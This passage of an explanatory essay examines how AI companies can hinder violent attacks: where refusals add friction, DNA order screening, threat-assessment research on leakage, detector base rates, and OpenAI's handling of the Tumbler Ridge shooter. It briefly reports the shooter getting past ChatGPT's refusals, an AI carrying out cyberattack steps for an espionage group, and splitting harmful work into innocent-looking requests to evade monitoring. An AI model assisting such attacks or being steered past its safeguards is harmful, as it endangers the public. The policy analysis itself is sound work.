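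An early step, such as choosing a method, can also change the odds of success at every later step. If a plotter has chosen a method with four remaining steps, each with a 50% chance of success, he has a 6.3% chance of completing it. If AI advice leads him to a method with a 70% chance at each of the four steps, his chance is 24%. Refusing to compare methods could then prevent more attacks than refusing help at any single later step. Whether it would prevent more deaths is less clear, because the advice may lead him to a method that is easier but kills fewer people.

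Cornish warns against treating scripts as fixed sequences of scenes. Offenders may reorder scenes, skip them or complete them another way, and practised offenders do so quickly. The arithmetic above therefore fits an isolated beginner better than an experienced group.

### Where friction does the most good

Researchers at Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to cyberattacks in 2025. They divided attacks into phases and looked for the ones that take attackers the most effort, because AI changes the threat most when it makes those phases much easier. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 5 to write a deceptive email and 80 to find a flaw in the victim's software. AI that writes the email instantly saves 5 hours, but AI that halves the search saves 40. A company that refused to write the email but helped with the search would be adding friction in the wrong place.

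Unlike in the mass-casualty script, nearly every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer. AI can carry out some of these steps itself, as it did for the espionage group GTG-1002, and the attacker has no chemical to buy or manual technique to learn. Apart from AI safeguards, a cyberattacker therefore faces fewer obstacles than someone building a physical weapon.

For physical weapons, a company has to decide how early in the script to refuse. Many students, novelists and journalists ask general questions about how terrorists choose their weapons, but hardly anyone asks why a particular dangerous preparation has failed. If one in a million people who ask the general question is dangerous, and one in a thousand who ask the specific question is, then refusing the general question turns away about a thousand times as many innocent people per dangerous person as refusing the specific one.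 But waiting for the specific question leaves less time for anyone to intervene.

A company can avoid part of this dilemma by answering the general question and keeping a record that the user asked it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that people can split harmful work into requests that each look innocent, which is a reason to monitor whole accounts. The company could then refuse only specific technical help, especially help with failures in production. The drawback is less privacy, because the company has to store and analyse the questions of a great many harmless people.

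### Screening orders for DNA

Some biological plots would require DNA that a commercial laboratory makes to order, so defenders can intervene when an attacker tries to acquire it. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a provider compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a match raises concern, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

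Unlike an AI refusal, screening of synthetic DNA orders applies whichever model the buyer consulted, including an open-weight model on his own computer. The buyer also has to persuade someone that he has a legitimate purpose, which a jailbreak can't do for him. But screening doesn't stop a plotter who gets what he needs another way, such as an insider with access to a laboratory's stocks. It may also become less reliable as AI designs sequences unlike any in the databases.

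Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary. Many providers belong to an industry consortium with a common protocol, but Gammack says that screening is costly and that a company that skips it may win the order. He works for a provider that already screens, so a legal requirement would burden his less careful competitors more than his own company, but the incentive he describes is real. Even if nine out of ten providers screen their orders, a patient buyer can look for the one that doesn't.

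A newer federal policy on DNA screening covers federally funded research, but Congress has not yet extended the requirement to everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. S. 3741, a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, would do so by having the Secretary of Commerce require providers to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The bill would also set up a place to test screening tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar requirements in that state.

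The most important gap in the present federal policy is that it covers only purchases made with research grants, which someone planning a mass-casualty attack is unlikely to use. The policy could still lead to screening of other orders. If grant holders may buy only from providers that screen, companies that want their business have to set up screening, and they may find it simpler to screen every order. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect abroad, where American rules on market access may lead foreign providers to adopt screening without a treaty. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and warns that jurisdictional limits, deadlock in Congress and industry influence over the rules could weaken the American effort.

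## Do people planning violence reveal it, and should AI companies report them?

Before the Palm Springs bombing, the bomber's relatives knew about the experiments in the garage but did not tell the authorities. Investigators often learn after an attack that somebody had noticed warning signs. Behavioral threat assessment tries to use these signs in time, to judge from a person's conduct whether he or she is moving toward violence and intervene if so. An AI company that finds a disturbing conversation has to make a similar judgement about a stranger, usually from text alone.

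### From grievance to attack

The method grew out of a US Secret Service study of assassins. Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, and found no single profile that fitted them. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had threatened the target directly beforehand, although many had told someone else about their plans or written about them in a diary. Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Most people who send threats never attack anyone, and someone who is buying a gun and studying a politician's schedule may never send a threat.

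Calhoun and Weston (2003) described the conduct to look for as a pathway. It begins with a grievance and continues with violent ideation, when the person starts to see violence as the answer. The person then researches and plans the attack, prepares for it (such as by getting a weapon), breaches the target's security and attacks. People can stop at any stage, and most people with a grievance go no further. A crime script includes some of the same steps, but it is a tool for obstructing the crime. The pathway traces the person's progress towards violence, starting early enough for somebody to talk him out of it.

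Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) listed eight "warning behaviours" that suggest growing risk. They wrote before modern chatbots, so the last column of this table is conjecture.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Would a chat show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning, preparation or approach | Often, as questions |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause | Yes, over many chats |
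| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or an heir to earlier attackers | Yes |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as a test of oneself | Only if the user mentions it |
| Energy burst | A sudden rise in activity related to the target | Perhaps |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of the intent | Depends on the definition |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is the only option left | Yes |
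| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police | Only if the user drafts it there |

### How often attackers tell someone

Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends that he intended some terrorist act. About four in five had let others know of their grievance.

An FBI study by Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) looked at 63 people who carried out active shooter attacks in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It found that 56% had leaked their intent, including seven of the eight attackers under 18 and 28 of the 55 adults. People who noticed worrying behaviour most often spoke to the future attacker or did nothing. Somebody reported the behaviour to the police in 41% of cases.

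The Secret Service's 2023 report on mass attacks in public places covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020. The Secret Service judged that nearly two-thirds of the attackers had done or communicated something that called for an immediate response. This measure is broader than leakage because it includes conduct as well as words.

All three figures depend on what investigators could find out afterwards. After a killing, police question people who knew the killer, and his friends report remarks as warnings that they would otherwise have forgotten. Some witnesses may also hide what they knew. Gill and colleagues included people whom police caught while they were still planning. Plotters who talk are easier to catch, so 64% may be too high for lone terrorists.

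### Why these rates don't predict who will attack

The studies give the share of attackers who leaked. A company that reads a violent message needs to know the share of people writing such messages who will attack. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(attack | leak) = P(leak | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(leak).

Suppose ten of a billion people are planning an attack and 56% of them leak it, while one person in a thousand says something similar in anger, in fiction or as a joke. Of the roughly one million people who make such statements, five or six would be planning an attack, or about one in 180,000. Even if all ten leaked their plans, the figure would only improve to one in 100,000, because almost all the statements would still come from people who aren't planning an attack.

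Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing attackers with people who worried others but did not attack. In 2014, Meloy and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with seventeen other students of concern. Five warning behaviours, including pathway and last resort, were clearly more common among the shooters. Leakage was not among them. The sample is tiny, but the leakage result makes sense, since students usually come to a school's attention by saying something alarming.

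Lists of attackers who used chatbots have the same flaw. Britain's Southport Inquiry, set up after the murder of three girls in 2024, reviewed more than 30 cases in which AI allegedly helped people plan mass-casualty attacks. OpenAI's Brian Fishman said the number was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news summary that gets the month of another attack wrong. He has a point, but ChatGPT's popularity doesn't show whether it made those attacks easier.

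### One billion users and ten planners

If ten of a service's billion users are planning an attack, a detector that flags all ten and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000 would still produce 100,000 false alarms. Only about one in 10,000 flagged people would be a planner. For half of the flagged people to be planners, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 100 million innocent users.

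The error rate here is per user. If it were per message, and each user sent a thousand messages a year, the same detector would produce 100 million false alarms a year.

Companies therefore have staff review the people a detector flags before reporting any of them to the police. The table continues the example with invented figures. A first review clears 99% of the innocent people but also mistakenly clears two real planners. A closer investigation clears 95% of the remaining innocent people but also two more planners.

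| Stage | Real planners | Innocent people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| After first review | 8 | 1,000 | 1 in 126 |
| After investigation | 6 | 50 | 1 in 9 |

At half an hour per case, the first review would take 50,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 25 people. A large company can afford that. Sending all 100,000 cases to the police would be indefensible, so base rates are a stronger argument against automatic reporting than against monitoring.

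Each review also wrongly clears some people who are planning violence, and the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the detector because they read the same text. Relatives, schools and police know things a company cannot see, such as whether the person has a gun or recently lost his job. Threat assessors try to combine this information, which is a reason to involve them in doubtful cases before asking police to act.

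### What OpenAI has admitted about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before shooting herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 wounded.

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to the Canadian government, signed by the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". After police released her name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system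 for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would report the first account if the company found it under its newer rules. O'Leary thereby admitted that the old threshold was too high for this case, but not that staff misapplied it. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported.

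Journalists have reported details that OpenAI has not confirmed. The reporter for Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reviewed part of the shooter's chat history and writes that she quickly moved to the second account, where she discussed weapons and mass shootings with ChatGPT over the following months. According to the article, ChatGPT sometimes refused, but she often got past its refusals. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that some OpenAI employees had urged the company to alert the authorities in June 2025.

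### What the lawsuits claim

British Columbia's lawsuit, filed in California in September 2026, alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province claims that one phone call could have prevented the attack. CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reports that a wounded girl's family alleges OpenAI knew specifically of long-range planning for a mass-casualty event. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims against the company and Altman in the private litigation.

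These are allegations, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Sharma, then the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. The lawyer Kyla Lee writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and the obstacles to winning are real.

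The most important ruling by early December came on the 3rd, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed the parties to black out one name and instructions for making weapons, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints publicly on 8 December. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. A change of government may affect the province's case. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that Sharma, whose party had lost an election, asked the incoming premier to confirm that his government would continue the case.

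### Would a call have prevented it?

The province's claim about one telephone call is true only if police would have had grounds to act in June 2025 and their action would have remained effective for eight months. Much of the preparation that Mother Jones describes came after the ban, from September onwards, so officers who visited in June might have found little. But Van Rootselaar had a history of psychiatric hospitalisation, and a warning from OpenAI could have meant much more to someone who already knew that than it did to the company's reviewers.

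Missing the second account may have been a worse mistake than the June decision. If OpenAI had connected it to the first, its staff could have watched a banned user return to the same subject for months, which would have been far better evidence of movement along the pathway than they had in June.

A person may also have known about the plan. In October, the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, who allegedly talked to Van Rootselaar every day on the messaging service Discord and gave her advice and money for the attack. Bryant has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy to commit murder. If the charge is true, Van Rootselaar did tell a third party about the plan, but he did not want to stop her.

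### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a direct contact with Canadian police. Several months earlier, OpenAI had asked mental health and law enforcement experts to help revise its criteria for referrals. Under the revised criteria, reviewers no longer needed a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the company investigates some of them further. It notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal. OpenAI may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Since July, it has also told these parents if it deactivates the teenager's account for violating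 its policies on violence.

In a further post on 30 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation with someone who seems to be fixating on serious violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

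The same post claimed "over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026" and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred at most about one in a million. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post doesn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many there were in earlier quarters. The total alone doesn't show how accurate the referral process is.

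One of the two cases OpenAI linked to is hard to judge, because the report may have saved a child or put an innocent man in jail. Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. These dates put the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was counting.

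### Duties to report

American law mostly allows companies to report threats without requiring them to. A federal statute lets online services give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2026) uses much the same test in its policy on government data requests. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

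Sharma has pressed Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code in response to AI. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. In the United States, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued in October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A judgment against the company could create something close to a duty to report, even without new legislation.

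Therapists' legal duties offer a precedent. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Many other states adopted similar duties. Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that a duty to report could backfire.

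Another precedent is the law requiring American online services to report child sexual abuse images they find. The national clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023, far more than police could investigate. Violent talk is much harder to classify than a known image. If a law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting too much, they would have a strong incentive to send police every case in the second row of the table above.

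### Refuse, ban, help or report

Refusing withholds help from someone planning violence, with only minor inconvenience to innocent users. But it does little for a person in crisis, and it alerts nobody unless someone reviews the conversation.

Banning a user stops the company from helping them through that account, but it may also end the only visible warning of violence. Threat assessors know this problem from schools and workplaces. Expelling a student who talks about killing classmates, for example, removes him from the people who could watch over him and may add to his grievance. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the ban didn't stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT, but OpenAI lost track of her. A company could instead leave the account open, withhold anything useful for violence and have staff keep reading the conversations. That would be hard to defend if the company misjudged the danger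 and the user attacked, and it means prolonged surveillance of somebody who may be harmless.

Offering help suits many of these people. The FBI found that nearly half of the active shooters it studied had been suicidal at some point before the attack, so a crisis line or a worried parent might reach some future attackers as well as people who would only hurt themselves. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools to use threat assessment or carry on as before. In the schools that used threat assessment, students who made threats were much more likely to get counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial was far too small to show whether threat assessment prevented attacks.

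Reporting can stop a person whom refusals and offers of help don't affect. Let *q* be the probability that the reported person is a real planner, *s* the chance that the police stop him, *L* the harm of the attack and *K* the harm of reporting an innocent person. Reporting is worthwhile if

*qsL* > (1 − *q*)*K*.

Suppose an attack does 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary but polite police visit, and police would stop half of the real planners. The company should report anyone whose chance of being a planner is above about one in 5,000. In the earlier example, that threshold excludes people flagged only by the detector but includes everyone left after the first review. If a mistaken report instead leads to weeks in jail, and this is 100 times as bad as a visit, the threshold rises to about one in 50. Only the people left after the full investigation would qualify. The right threshold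 depends on what police do with a report, so a company may need different thresholds for different countries.

The formula leaves out the effect on other users. Many people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Some people who have violent thoughts but don't intend to act on them may stop discussing them with a service that could direct them to help. Others may move to open-weight models. The Edwards study suggests these losses could be substantial, but nobody has measured them for chatbots.

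Most users who alarm a reviewer would be better served by a refusal and an offer of help than by a report. A report makes sense when there is evidence of preparation as well as violent talk. Ideally, it should go to a threat assessment team that can make inquiries before anyone visits the user. When a company bans a user for planning violence, it should at least consider reporting them at the same time, because it may never encounter them again.

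### Does a private chat count as leakage?

Leakage usually means communicating an intent to commit violence to a third party. A chat may not fit this definition, because a chatbot is not a person and many users probably assume that nobody else will read what they type. In that respect, a chat is more like a diary, though a company stores it. But Mary Ellen O'Toole, who popularised the term in a 2000 FBI report on school shooters, used a broader definition that included unintentional clues and diary entries. A chat can count as leakage under that definition.

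The definition matters because the FBI's 56% comes mostly from what attackers told or showed other people. People may confess more to a chatbot because it never looks shocked, or less because it can't admire or fear them. Companies could compare what known attackers told chatbots with what they told friends, but only a few such records are public so far.

Much of what an attacker types may not be leakage under either definition. Asking how to get a weapon is research, which is part of the pathway whether or not he says why he wants one. Such questions can be better evidence than a statement of intent, because people often say violent things they don't mean but have less reason to work out the practical details. But hunters, novelists and worried parents also ask about weapons, so a reviewer needs to see practical questions together with some sign of a target or a grievance.

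### Do the most secretive planners leak?

The people in these studies mostly used guns or simple bombs. Those who want to kill thousands with a biological or chemical weapon are too few for anyone to calculate a leakage rate, and the best-known cases show no consistent pattern. Aum Shinrikyo kept its weapons work within a small inner circle, yet Asahara spoke about sarin in sermons before the subway attack. Breivik concealed his plans for years, then emailed his manifesto to about a thousand people shortly before his bomb exploded, too late for anyone to act on the warning.

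Such people may leak less often. Many school shooters are teenagers who want their peers to notice them, and the FBI found that adults leaked less often. In a long project, people who talk are also more likely to be caught before they attack. Suppose half of 100 planners leak, and the police stop 80% of those who do and 10% of those who don't. Ten leakers and 45 quiet planners would go on to attack, so only 18% of the attackers would have leaked. Groups are more likely to leak, since every extra member is another person who might talk.

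Someone who keeps a plan for violence secret may still have to ask for technical help, and he can do that without expressing anger or naming a target. Systems that look for violent language would miss him. To catch him, a company would have to notice the technical questions and check whether he has a legitimate reason for asking.

The word "imminent" in OpenAI's threshold also fits this kind of person poorly. It suits a shooter who plans to act on Friday, but someone with a two-year project poses no imminent danger until the last few weeks, when he may no longer need the chatbot. Threat assessors ask how far a person has moved along the pathway to violence. By that test, sustained work on a mass-casualty weapon would justify a report long before the person had chosen a date for an attack.
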